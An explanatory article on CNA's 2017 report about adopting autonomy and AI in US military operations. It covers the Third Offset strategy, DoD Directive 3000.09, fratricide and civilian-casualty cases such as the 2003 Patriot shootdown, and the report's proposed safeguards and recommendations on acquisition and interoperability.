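# "Insights for the Third Offset": CNA's 2017 Report on Autonomy and AI in Military Operations

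## The report and the Pentagon strategy it was written for

*Insights for the Third Offset* is an 84-page report on how the US military could adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, meaning a system's ability to make decisions and act without human intervention. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, wrote the report, which is dated September 2017. The Third Offset was a Pentagon effort to regain a military edge over China and Russia, largely through AI and autonomy. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced it in November 2014.

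Lewis's central claim is that old lessons apply to the new technology. The US military had already spent years trying to buy equipment faster, to make its systems work together, and to stop killing civilians and its own troops by mistake. On its web page for the report, CNA presents AI and autonomy as a new setting for problems "that have been seen before". This is as much a prediction as a finding, and a study of how people failed will be less useful if autonomous weapons fail in entirely new ways. This account of the argument is based on that web page and CNA's two-page summary, *Insights for the Third Offset*.

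### CNA and Larry Lewis

CNA, formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, is a nonprofit. It has two parts, a federally funded research and development centre (a private body that does long-term research for the government) and an Institute for Public Research (CNA, 2024). Its clients include the US Navy and the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025. In October 2017 CNA opened a Center for Autonomy and AI with Lewis as director. The Center's stated purpose, in CNA's *Our Mission*, is to help the military incorporate these technologies effectively. In the report, Lewis likewise takes adoption as the goal, examines how to do it well, and argues that the US can do so without giving up its principles.

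According to CNA's staff profile, *Larry Lewis*, Lewis holds a doctorate in physical chemistry and spent a decade analysing real operations for the department's Joint Lessons Learned studies. With Sarah Sewall, Lewis wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for three senior commanders, including General David Petraeus, who called it "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection". Lewis later advised the State Department's human rights bureau and sat on the US delegation to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum in Geneva where states discuss lethal autonomous weapons. In *CNA Statement to UN Group of Government Experts*, Lewis (2018) told CCW delegates of having taken part since 2016, "first as a diplomat and now as a scientist".

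That career helps explain why a report on AI strategy deals at length with what Lewis calls inadvertent engagement, an attack that hits people or objects the attacker did not mean to hit, chiefly civilians or friendly forces. When it hits one's own or allied troops, it is called fratricide, or friendly fire. Lewis told the BBC in 2018, after an air strike in Yemen, that civilians die in two ways. In collateral damage, the target is valid and civilians happen to be near it. In misidentification, the attacker mistakes civilians for a valid target. Using a smaller bomb may spare bystanders, but it does not protect people mistaken for the enemy. Armed forces guard against inadvertent engagement with identification friend or foe (IFF), the equipment and signals that friendly forces use to recognise one another, and with deconfliction. Deconfliction means arranging routes, areas, times and shared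 information to prevent mistaken attacks on friendly forces or civilians.

### Three offsets

In defence planning, an offset is a way of cancelling an opponent's advantage without matching it weapon for weapon. The fullest account of the American offsets is *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), published by the RAND Corporation, another research organisation. It draws on interviews with many of the officials involved.

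In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe. President Eisenhower believed that tripling the American force would cripple the economy, so he threatened massive nuclear retaliation instead. The threat lost credibility as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. From the mid-1970s, the Pentagon therefore turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth so that outnumbered NATO forces could destroy the second wave of a Soviet invasion before it reached the front.

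Eisenhower's strategy was only later called the First Offset, mostly by people making the case for a third. The numbering implies that the first two worked, but Gentile and colleagues think this can't be proved because the invasion both were meant to defeat never came. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told them the "myth" was still useful because it gave people permission to think differently.

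Robert Work, a retired Marine Corps artillery colonel, had argued for years at Washington think tanks and as a Navy official for investment in uncrewed systems. In early 2014 he watched an online video in which Paul Kaminski, who had played a lead role in developing stealth, described how the US had twice used technology to offset Soviet strengths. That history gave Work the story he needed. In May he became Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking post. By November he had won over Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel, who signed the strategy's founding memo on the 15th and gave a speech about it the same day. The strategy's official name was the Defense Innovation Initiative. Work later thought it might have been wiser to stick with that name, because "Third Offset" provoked more resistance.

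Hagel's speech did not commit the Pentagon to any particular technology. Work was often more definite. A study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, persuaded Work that autonomy would be a key component of any new offset, and perhaps the main one. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, lists the five building blocks that Work drew from this and a parallel study:

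- autonomous deep-learning systems, which learn from data and act on what they find;
- human-machine collaboration, in which computers help people make decisions;
- assisted human operations, in which machines help people carry out tasks;
- advanced human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems fight together;
- network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, which share information but attack only targets that a person has chosen.

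The 2017 budget proposal sought $18 billion for the strategy over five years, including $3 billion for human-machine teaming. The first year's $3.6 billion was less than 1 percent of the defence budget. Some of the work was modest. DoD Live, the Pentagon's official blog, gave the example of modifying an existing small bomb to work without GPS in case an enemy jammed the signal.

Officials insisted that new ways of fighting mattered as much as new machines. But in *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) argued that the Third Offset was still substantially a technology strategy, and that the United States might not be able to stay ahead in AI.

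Hasik's doubt relates to what made this offset different from the first two. The Department of Defense had paid for most of the technology behind those, as Lewis's colleague Andrew Ilachinski noted in a separate CNA paper in October 2017. It could also keep that technology in the country. Matt Turpin, a Pentagon official who worked on the Third Offset, illustrated the change for RAND's historians with Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. The US had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because it feared Soviet engineers would copy the electronics. Turpin said such a ban was impossible by the mid-2010s because China would be supplying the parts.

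CNA predicts on its web page that commercial research on the underlying technology "will dwarf" the military's. This is clearer for AI than for research in general. Ashton Carter, Hagel's successor, proposed $72 billion for defence research and development in 2017, which he said was double what Google, Apple and Intel had together spent the year before. But that money covered every kind of military technology, and the advances in AI were coming from companies, many of which had little interest in selling to the Pentagon. China, Russia or an armed group could also use whatever those companies put on the market.

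### Publication in autumn 2017

Work, the strategy's champion, left office on 14 July 2017, before the report appeared. CNA gives the report's publication date as 1 September but lists it among Lewis's publications under 19 October, and the Center for Autonomy and AI launched on 20 October, according to CNA's *Latest News*. The launch included a panel with Lewis titled "Autonomy and AI in Military Operations: Opportunities and Challenges", according to CNA's *Events*, and the report sometimes goes by a similar name.

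On the same day, 19 October, someone at a wargaming workshop asked General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, whether the Third Offset still existed. Selva said it did, but added that the new Defense Secretary, James Mattis, saw it as a way to get new capabilities from which to build strategies, not a strategy itself. Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the programme's main coordinating panel only once, and the panel stopped meeting in mid-2018.

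The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (December 2017) notes that Mattis did not use the phrase, though he did want private companies to have more influence on the department. It also reports complaints from defence analysts. Some thought an outdated procurement system would hold the US back whatever it invested. Others thought the strategy pursued technology for its own sake, and a few saw it as an excuse for more spending.

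Gentile and colleagues viewed the end of the Third Offset more favourably. They thought it wound down largely because Work had won the argument, since the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas, above all that China and Russia were strategic competitors. They left open whether the technology had offset anything. Their judgement relies heavily on interviews with people who had built the programme, a limitation they acknowledge. The title of Lewis's report awkwardly referred to a label that the Pentagon's new leaders were dropping, but the report remained relevant because any military that wanted to use AI would face the difficulties it dealt with.

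### The rules for autonomous weapons in 2017

The United States already had a policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as the directive is titled, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". Administrative changes in May 2017 did not alter the directive's substance. The lethal autonomous weapon of public debate is an autonomous weapon system with the power to kill. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that a human operator has selected.

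The design of all these weapons had to leave commanders and operators with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". What it does lay down in detail is who must approve a weapon. Three classes could go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that an uncrewed one which lost contact with its operator would not go on to choose new targets;
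- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Anything else needed the approval of three senior officials: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to approve it before formal development began and again before the weapon was fielded. Among other things, they had to confirm that tests had covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do, and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon. If the military need was urgent, the Deputy Secretary could waive every requirement except the legal review.

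The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though many people believed it did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. In 2017, a US commander could in principle use a lethal autonomous weapon once it had passed the review. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) replaced the directive in January 2023.

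The debate in Geneva was about whether anyone should have such weapons. The CCW exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. By CNA's count, about a dozen states wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them, and some campaign groups and prominent scientists agreed. They feared civilian deaths and doubted that a machine could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions. Military leaders also worried about friendly fire.

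Delegates increasingly agreed that human control was the remedy, but they disagreed about what it meant. Many took it to mean that a person makes the final decision to fire. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, had proposed in 2016 that people should be involved throughout the process of choosing and attacking a target. Lewis adopted that position in a CNA paper published in spring 2018, after the Third Offset report. In it, Lewis criticised the Geneva talks for treating risk as largely theoretical and for relying too much on having a person pull the trigger.

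### Three challenges

Slow procurement is the first obstacle in Lewis's report. When anyone can buy the newest technology, the advantage goes to whoever uses it first, and the Pentagon's purchasing system is rarely fast. Sadler, a Navy captain, had made the point by comparing the American F-35 fighter, which was seven years behind schedule, with China's J-20, which was built and flown within two years. The comparison is rough, since a test flight is far from a working fleet, and American officials suspected that the J-20's designers had used stolen US data. But the concern was common at CNA. Another report in its list of AI studies lists the gap between the pace of commercial innovation and that of military purchasing as one of four problems facing the Defense Department.

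The next problem is poor interoperability, meaning that separate military systems have trouble exchanging information and working together. CNA describes "significant and persistent" trouble in the US record, which made forces less effective and raised the risk of fratricide and civilian casualties. The report warns that autonomous systems could make this worse. The warning is a reasonable extrapolation from older networks, because a machine that receives bad or missing data will stop and ask, as a human operator might, only if its designers have provided for it.

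The remaining challenge is the controversy over lethal autonomous weapons. CNA's summary presents it chiefly as something that could limit the "ability and will" of the United States to field and use them. Campaigners for a ban would say that the weapons are the problem and that the dispute is a healthy reaction to it. Lewis proposed both to make the weapons safer, using lessons from past operations, and to win over those who had to trust them, including American commanders, allies, Congress and civil society groups.

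The report's recommendations to the Pentagon fall into four groups: becoming an effective "fast follower", which means adopting others' innovations quickly instead of inventing them first; prioritising the interoperability of autonomous systems; promoting freedom of action for autonomy and AI in operations; and helping lethal autonomous weapons avoid inadvertent engagements.

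## How mistaken attacks happen, and the safeguards the report proposed

Lewis's case for safer autonomous weapons starts with people, who often attack the wrong target because they misjudge what they see. Lewis presented the evidence in *Redefining Human Control*, the CNA (2018) paper on the Geneva talks, which cites the Third Offset report. By Lewis's account, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In major combat in Iraq in 2003, fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties (17 percent).

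"Casualties" means different things in these two figures. For Afghan civilians, Lewis counts the wounded as well as the dead. The 17 percent for Iraq is almost certainly a share of combat deaths alone, because the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Iraqi Freedom (OIF) U.S. Casualty Status* (2010) lists exactly 109 Americans killed in action between 19 March and 30 April 2003, with 30 non-hostile deaths and 545 wounded listed separately.

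Lewis's count of 19 friendly-fire deaths is also uncertain. At Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, pilots of American A-10 attack aircraft repeatedly struck a company of US Marines after hearing that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. Lewis writes that US fire killed at least ten Marines. But according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released*, investigators attributed eight of the battle's 18 deaths to the enemy and could not determine what caused the other ten. If Lewis's 19 includes those ten, the undisputed share falls to about 8 percent. Investigations can also raise such counts. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the number of friendly-fire deaths in the 1991 Gulf War rose from 10 to 35 as officials investigated.

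Some of Lewis's cases involve errors of perception. In Kunar province in May 2011, US soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four figures moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a slung weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers killed one and wounded four.

In Uruzgan province in February 2010, the people who fired lacked information that others had. A Predator drone crew followed a convoy for about three and a half hours while image analysts at another site studied the video. The analysts told the crew that children were present, but they had no direct link to the American troops on the ground, who never received the warning. Helicopters attacked the convoy when it was about 12 kilometres from the troops, causing 23 civilian casualties (Lewis does not divide these into dead and wounded). The pilots stopped firing when they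 saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear.

### The Patriot shootdown of 2 April 2003

The case most relevant to autonomous weapons involves the Patriot, a ground-based system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

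On 2 April 2003 two US Navy F/A-18C fighters were flying south after a bombing mission over Baghdad. A Patriot battalion had moved into the Karbala Gap in central Iraq to protect advancing US troops from a threatened chemical attack. In CNA's 2018 paper, Lewis describes what happened next:

1. An American E-3C early warning aircraft tracked the fighters and reported them as friendly.
2. The Patriot tracked them too, but held them as "unknown" and did not match its track to the E-3C's.
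3. The Patriot misclassified the leading fighter as a ballistic missile that was going to land in the area it was defending.
4. The operator ordered the firing units into operate mode without examining the track information.
5. A few seconds later the system fired automatically. The interceptor destroyed the fighter and killed its pilot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains why the operator's order was dangerous. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In March a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. On 2 April the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should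 prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

Hawley also disagrees with Lewis about the machine's error. In Hawley's account, the "missile" was a false track caused by radar interference, not a real object. The interceptor's seeker found no missile, but it did find the F/A-18. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied the role of software in military accidents, describes in *Machine Failing* (2024) how such "ghost tracks" arose when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft.

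Lewis is more interested in what people could have done earlier. Planners chose to put Patriots in the Karbala Gap and did not set up return corridors for aircraft flying back to base. The E-3C's crew did not work with the Patriot units to build a shared picture of the sky. The Patriot's operators did not compare their own radar data with other information, because their training and doctrine had not stressed it. They also did not tell higher command, which might have known more, that they were about to engage.

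The Army had also prepared for a different war. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, cites a Defense Science Board finding that the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. With that many sorties, a system that misidentified only one flight in 4,000 as a missile would produce about ten false alarms, more than the nine real attacks.

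### What reduced the harm

In Afghanistan, the international force had tried new rules in 2005, 2007 and 2008 without stopping the worst incidents. In May 2009, an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by the American estimate. General Stanley McChrystal, the force's new commander, believed such deaths were undermining the whole mission.

Under McChrystal, planners began to weigh the risk to civilians before an operation. For example, they might post snipers in advance so that troops who ran into trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff watched an area to learn its "pattern of life", the normal activity that soldiers might otherwise mistake for a threat. Lewis thinks these changes worked because they left troops with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

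Civilian casualties caused by the force fell, with no apparent harm to its missions or rise in its own casualties. Lewis does not say in the 2018 paper how much they fell, and the force changed many things at once, so it is hard to know which changes mattered most. The main sources are also Lewis's own earlier work, including Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. Still, the explanation is plausible and fits cases like Kunar, where soldiers expecting an attack had to interpret an ambiguous scene.

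Fratricide was easier to reduce. The US improved its identification equipment, training and procedures, and friendly troops can carry devices that identify them, which civilians generally can't. But most of the fratricide happened in the early, more intense phases of the two wars, so it might have fallen somewhat even without these improvements.

Lewis compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan and found that drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents, even though many people had expected their good cameras and precise weapons to reduce harm to civilians. Lewis blamed a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and a belief in the drone's precision that led forces to adopt inadequate targeting procedures.

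Lewis limits this finding to that period and setting. The study used classified data running to mid-2011, according to emptywheel (2013), a blog relaying a report in the Guardian. The newspaper described drone strikes as ten times "more deadly" to civilians, which is different from counting incidents, since an incident may involve one wounded person or twenty dead. The comparison is good evidence that having a precise weapon does not ensure that people use it precisely. But people flew these drones and decided when to fire, so it can't show how an autonomous weapon would perform.

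### The five safeguards

The report's fourth group of recommendations applies these lessons to lethal autonomous weapons. CNA's summary lists five safeguards: monitoring for misidentifications, robust IFF, using available information for deconfliction, considering civilian casualties, and developing criteria for senior review under Directive 3000.09. The Patriot case is a useful test of these safeguards, although some apply to it much better than others.

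Monitoring for misidentifications would mean recording a weapon's wrong classifications, including near misses, and correcting the cause. There had been plenty of warning about the Patriot. Hawley recalls reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, and Ding notes that operational tests had revealed a risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training, and a Patriot shot down the Tornado after mistaking it for such a missile. Monitoring is of little use unless someone has to act on the results. Corrections also need monitoring, since the standby arrangement that followed the Tornado's loss made the misunderstanding on 2 April possible.

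Robust IFF would give a weapon a dependable signal that an aircraft is friendly. A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in Iraq, and that the problem had already appeared in exercises. But if Hawley is right about the false track, better IFF might not have saved the F/A-18's pilot, because the Patriot would have been targeting a nonexistent missile, with no transponder to answer an IFF signal. The system would also have had to check for friendly aircraft near the interceptor's path.

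Mistaken attacks still happen with modern equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely, and a second jet dodged another missile. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute, notes that everyone involved had modern IFF and a shared data link. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account of the investigation, according to which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

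Using available information for deconfliction fits the Patriot case best, because the E-3C had already identified the fighters as friendly. An autonomous weapon could be programmed to compare its own track with everyone else's, and with the planned return corridors, before it fires. But this takes time, and a ballistic missile may leave very little. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation for every shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because missile attacks often unfold too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

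The Army later adopted a compromise. Atherton reports that by 2020 crews could engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. That rule alone would not have saved either jet in 2003, because the Patriot had classified both as missiles.

Considering civilian casualties has little direct bearing on a fight between a Patriot battery and a military jet. Lewis is too optimistic, though, in naming air defence as a setting where civilians are rare or easy to identify. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

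Lewis's practical advice on protecting civilians includes waiting for better information ("tactical patience") and looking again for civilians nobody had noticed. An uncrewed weapon could wait longer than a frightened soldier, or move closer to check, because its owner can accept its loss. This is one of Lewis's better arguments for autonomy, but it applies less well to a Patriot, which protects people who would be in danger while it waited.

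With criteria for senior review, officials would know what to look for before they approve an autonomous weapon under the Department of Defense's directive. For a system like the Patriot, they might check whether the weapon compares its targets against other units' data, or whether any routine order can start an attack by accident. The directive did not exist in 2003, and its exemption for human-supervised defensive weapons might well cover a system like the Patriot, in which case better criteria would make no difference to it.

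### Whether human error is an argument for machines

Lewis shows that people make mistakes with lethal force. At a 2017 meeting in Geneva, an observer worried that an autonomous weapon could not tell when an apparent combatant was mentally ill. Lewis replied in the 2018 paper that US soldiers in Afghanistan had killed mentally ill people who seemed to pose a threat, and learned of their condition only afterwards.

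But this doesn't show that a machine would do better. Showing that would require comparing how often each makes mistakes in similar conditions. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wrote that autonomous weapons could reduce accidental engagements "if properly designed, tested, and used". Lewis recommends measuring the two rates, and adds that if autonomous weapons proved safer, IHL might oblige states to use them as a feasible precaution. Nobody had those figures in 2018. Lewis cites a discouraging civilian example, a 2015 study that found early self-driving cars were five times as likely as conventional ones to be in a crash, though other drivers were always at fault.

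The incidents are also a biased sample, because Lewis chose ones in which human judgement had failed, and cases in which a soldier correctly holds fire are seldom studied. CNA's later report, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), analyses the causes of thousands of incidents. The larger sample makes the list of causes more reliable, but a collection of harmful incidents still leaves out the occasions when people judged correctly.

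The Patriot of 2003 followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Lewis acknowledges in passing that its functions were "automated, not autonomous". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, treats the spread of machine learning into more kinds of operation as a new phase of warfare, unlike the use of older and more "bounded" autonomous systems. Ding puts more weight on continuity, because military AI will still be software that contractors write and soldiers have to use. Ding's view seems right for failures of training, purchasing and communication, which do not depend on how the software works. We can learn much less from the Patriot about how often a learning system will misclassify a target, or in what circumstances.

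Hawley and Ding both think that the shootdowns had deeper causes than one operator's lapse. Hawley stresses the crews and the institution behind them. After the Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army trusted the system's automatic mode too much, cut training and used less experienced crews. It then expected these crews to sit through long hours of boredom and spot a rare error within a minute or so, which people are very bad at doing. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

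Ding argues that better crews would not have been enough, since the Patriot's poor IFF left even an experienced operator with little time or information to overrule the system. The problem stemmed from how the Pentagon bought software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements before contractors design and build the system. Soldiers try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Hawley makes the same criticism, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

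Ding's theory explains the known IFF faults well. It explains the F/A-18 case less well, as Ding partly concedes, because the ghost tracks were relatively hard to foresee. Hawley's explanation fits that case better, because the officer who gave the order did not understand or remember what the system would do with it. None of Lewis's five safeguards deals directly with that problem, though elsewhere the report recommends training for operators.

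### Where human control belongs

Lewis argued for human control throughout the targeting process, noting that US military doctrine already defines control to include planning, setting priorities and deconfliction, which all happen before a weapon is fired. Lewis wanted delegates in Geneva to focus on how often a weapon hits the wrong people. States could start with easier settings, such as missile defence, and learn from those before trying harder ones.

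Others wanted to keep a person at the end of the process as well. Article 36, a British campaign group, said that weapons operating without human control over each engagement "should not be considered acceptable". The International Committee of the Red Cross agreed that people should exercise control during development and activation, but thought they would probably still need control at the final step, either to pull the trigger or to be able to call off the attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation now wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal force.

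Lewis's evidence supports adding earlier controls but gives little reason to remove the last one, a person's decision whether to fire. The Afghan reforms moved many decisions earlier and still left that one to a person. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots noticed the coloured clothing and stopped the attack, too late for many of the victims but before it could kill more.

However, a human operator may have little control in practice. Lewis warns that people tend to trust a computer's recommendation, even when it only suggests targets and they make the decision. Hawley saw the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" of air defences come to mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. A legal minimum for human control would have to cover the operator's training, information and time to decide, because the Patriot crew of 2003 would have met a standard that required only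 a human operator.

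## Adopting AI quickly, connecting systems and keeping permission to use them

The report's other three groups of recommendations cover how the Pentagon acquires AI, whether its systems can work together, and whether commanders, allies and legislators will accept their use.

### The fast follower

Until the mid-1980s the US government paid for more than half of the world's research and development. By 2016 its share was about a tenth, according to an article in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association. The article described three options for the Pentagon. It could try to invent the best technology in every field that matters to war, which the article called impractical. It could become a fast follower and base its purchasing partly on technology from outside the defence industry. Or it could follow while also using investment and early orders to steer companies towards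 military needs.

Lewis recommended that the Pentagon become a fast follower. A follower avoids much of the expense and risk of pioneering, and if companies are going to outspend the military on AI, the Pentagon gains little by duplicating their work. But this approach requires adopting new technology quickly. Lewis's colleague Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, put the average time from the first formal study of the options to a usable system at 91 months, or more than seven and a half years. For information technology, the category that covers most AI, the average was 81 months. In roughly that time, commercial researchers had gone from their first experiments with deep learning on graphics processors to beating a world champion at the board game Go.

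The comparison is a little unfair. The purchasing figures come from a 2009 Defense Science Board report and measure the time until troops have a working system, whereas the Go program was a research demonstration. Still, Ilachinski thought the ordinary purchasing process had hardly changed, and that most of the progress had come from special offices that worked around it.

CNA's summary lists five steps towards becoming a fast follower. One is to build the Pentagon's own technical expertise, which it needs to judge what companies are offering. But a study from the Office of Naval Research (2017) describes a "heated battle for talent" in which Uber had hired 40 university researchers from a single centre. Sadler thought a corps of military roboticists would take several years to build and was perhaps the most pressing investment.

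The Pentagon would also have to set priorities for its own research. Hasik hoped it would stick to work with mainly military uses and leave projects such as self-driving trucks to companies like Alphabet or Ford, which stood to earn far more from them. CNA recounts that the strategists behind the Third Offset had also worried about priorities, fearing a "peanut butter spread" in which the military would adopt AI enthusiastically but haphazardly.

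Another of the steps is to monitor commercial developments and integrate them. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that many commercial AI applications need significant modification before the military can use them, and that some companies object to defence work on ethical grounds. Schaft, a small Japanese company, came first in a Pentagon robotics contest in 2013, but Google bought it and it did no more work for the department. In *Recommendations for the US Government's 2018 AI R&D Strategy Update*, Lewis pointed to the dispute over Google's part in Project Maven, which used AI to classify images in drone video. Lewis thought such disputes might make it harder for the United States than for Russia or China to work with industry. In the same paper, Lewis left open whether to move first or follow fast, despite having recommended following a year earlier.

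The remaining steps are to track what rivals are developing and to learn "in stride", while operations are under way. Rivals were worth watching. Ilachinski noted that a major AI conference in January 2017 had, for the first time, accepted as many papers from China as from the United States. Learning in stride is the step closest to Lewis's background in studying operations, and the Pentagon can't buy it from a technology company.

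A year before Lewis's report, Sadler had used "fast followers" to mean America's rivals, Russia and China. They had nearly caught up in long-range precision weapons by stealing and copying technology, which saved them much of the development cost. Sadler wanted the United States to adopt learning machines first and stay ahead of them.

Lewis and Sadler disagree less than their wording suggests. Both wanted faster purchasing, and the Pentagon could follow companies, as Lewis wanted, and still get AI into service before China did. They differ mainly over secrecy. Sadler's plan depends on keeping the most sensitive parts of the technology away from spies, while Lewis expected other states and armed groups to be able to exploit commercial advances just as well.

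Hasik's objection is more serious. If rivals have access to the same commercial AI, the United States may gain no lasting advantage from it and could even end up worse off. American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and huge stocks of supplies. If widely available AI makes precision weapons better at attacking concentrated forces, China might be the one to offset the United States. Hasik compares this to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made all other battleships obsolescent, including Britain's, and almost gave Germany hope of catching up. As an alternative, Hasik suggests a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would require no technological leap.

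This suggests that fast following is mainly a way for the Pentagon to avoid falling behind. That isn't a reason to ignore AI, because American bases would be just as exposed if the Pentagon did. The Naval Institute article makes a similar point, that "simply trailing the market leaders" was unlikely to set the US military apart. To gain an advantage, the US would have to combine and use the technology better than others do, and its record of combining systems was poor.

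### Making systems work together

When two systems can't share data, each acts on incomplete information. One may waste time searching for a target the other has already found. Worse, one may treat an aircraft as unknown when the other has identified it as friendly, as the Patriot did in 2003.

Hasik describes an expensive attempt to solve the problem. From 2003 the Army and its contractors, Boeing and SAIC, worked on Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 crewed and uncrewed systems that would share one communications network. In 2008 an independent review called the network's stability and its ability to grow "an unresolved technical challenge". The Defense Secretary cancelled the programme the next year, and in 2017 the Army still had not met its goals for battlefield radios.

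Systems need more than common data formats to work together. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguish between technical and operational interoperability. Technical interoperability concerns the links between systems, while operational interoperability also requires testing, certification, training and control over software versions. Two units with compatible equipment may still fail to work together because one has missed an update.

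Connecting systems quickly becomes a larger task as the number of types grows. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a longer study from January 2017, Ilachinski reported that the Pentagon's fleet of uncrewed aircraft had grown from 163 in 2003 to almost 11,000 in 2013. Most of these were copies of a few models, but each new type may have to work with all the others. Going from 10 types to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

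Autonomy adds another difficulty, because people make up for many of the gaps between machines. A pilot who is unsure about a target can radio someone and ask. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, imagines a case without such a person in its *Lessons in Learning* (2025). In 2035, a commander sends two attack drones from different manufacturers towards what looks like an enemy tank. One drone identifies it as a tank, and the other, with equally high confidence, identifies it as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming has cut off their operators, the batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

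The story is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often drones would disagree like this, but it shows that drones with a perfect data link could still have no rule for deciding which findings to believe. Wallin therefore wants the Pentagon to explore behavioural standards, the machine equivalent of the procedures that human operators learn. These might cover how drones avoid collisions and stay out of one another's lines of fire. A cautious rule would call off the attack if any drone identified the target as friendly, but an enemy who learned of the rule might try to exploit it by fooling a single drone.

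Greater autonomy can also help systems work together. In *Designing Unmanned Systems with Greater Autonomy*, Gonzales and Harting (2014) of RAND blamed some interoperability problems on incompatible communications and too little autonomy in uncrewed systems. They proposed a partly open design that would let engineers add new autonomous functions as modules. A drone that can do more by itself presumably suffers less when a link fails, but it still has to avoid firing on friendly forces nearby.

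Lewis's recommendations on interoperability are mostly about management. They include keeping a programme's attention on the problem, writing requirements into policy, reducing risk through live events, and combining experiments with data and analysis. One such event was Bold Quest, a multinational exercise in autumn 2016. According to a briefing from the NDIA, a defence industry association, its organisers planned to give pilots supporting ground troops the positions of friendly forces, partly to prevent fratricide. Collecting data matters because an exercise without accidents can still include several near misses that nobody noticed.

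Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, another think tank, questions the Pentagon's habit of setting standards and requirements in advance. The department can't predict every combination of forces it will need, so Clark prefers tools that let systems with different data formats exchange information as needed. One such tool, STITCHES, grew out of Pentagon-funded research.

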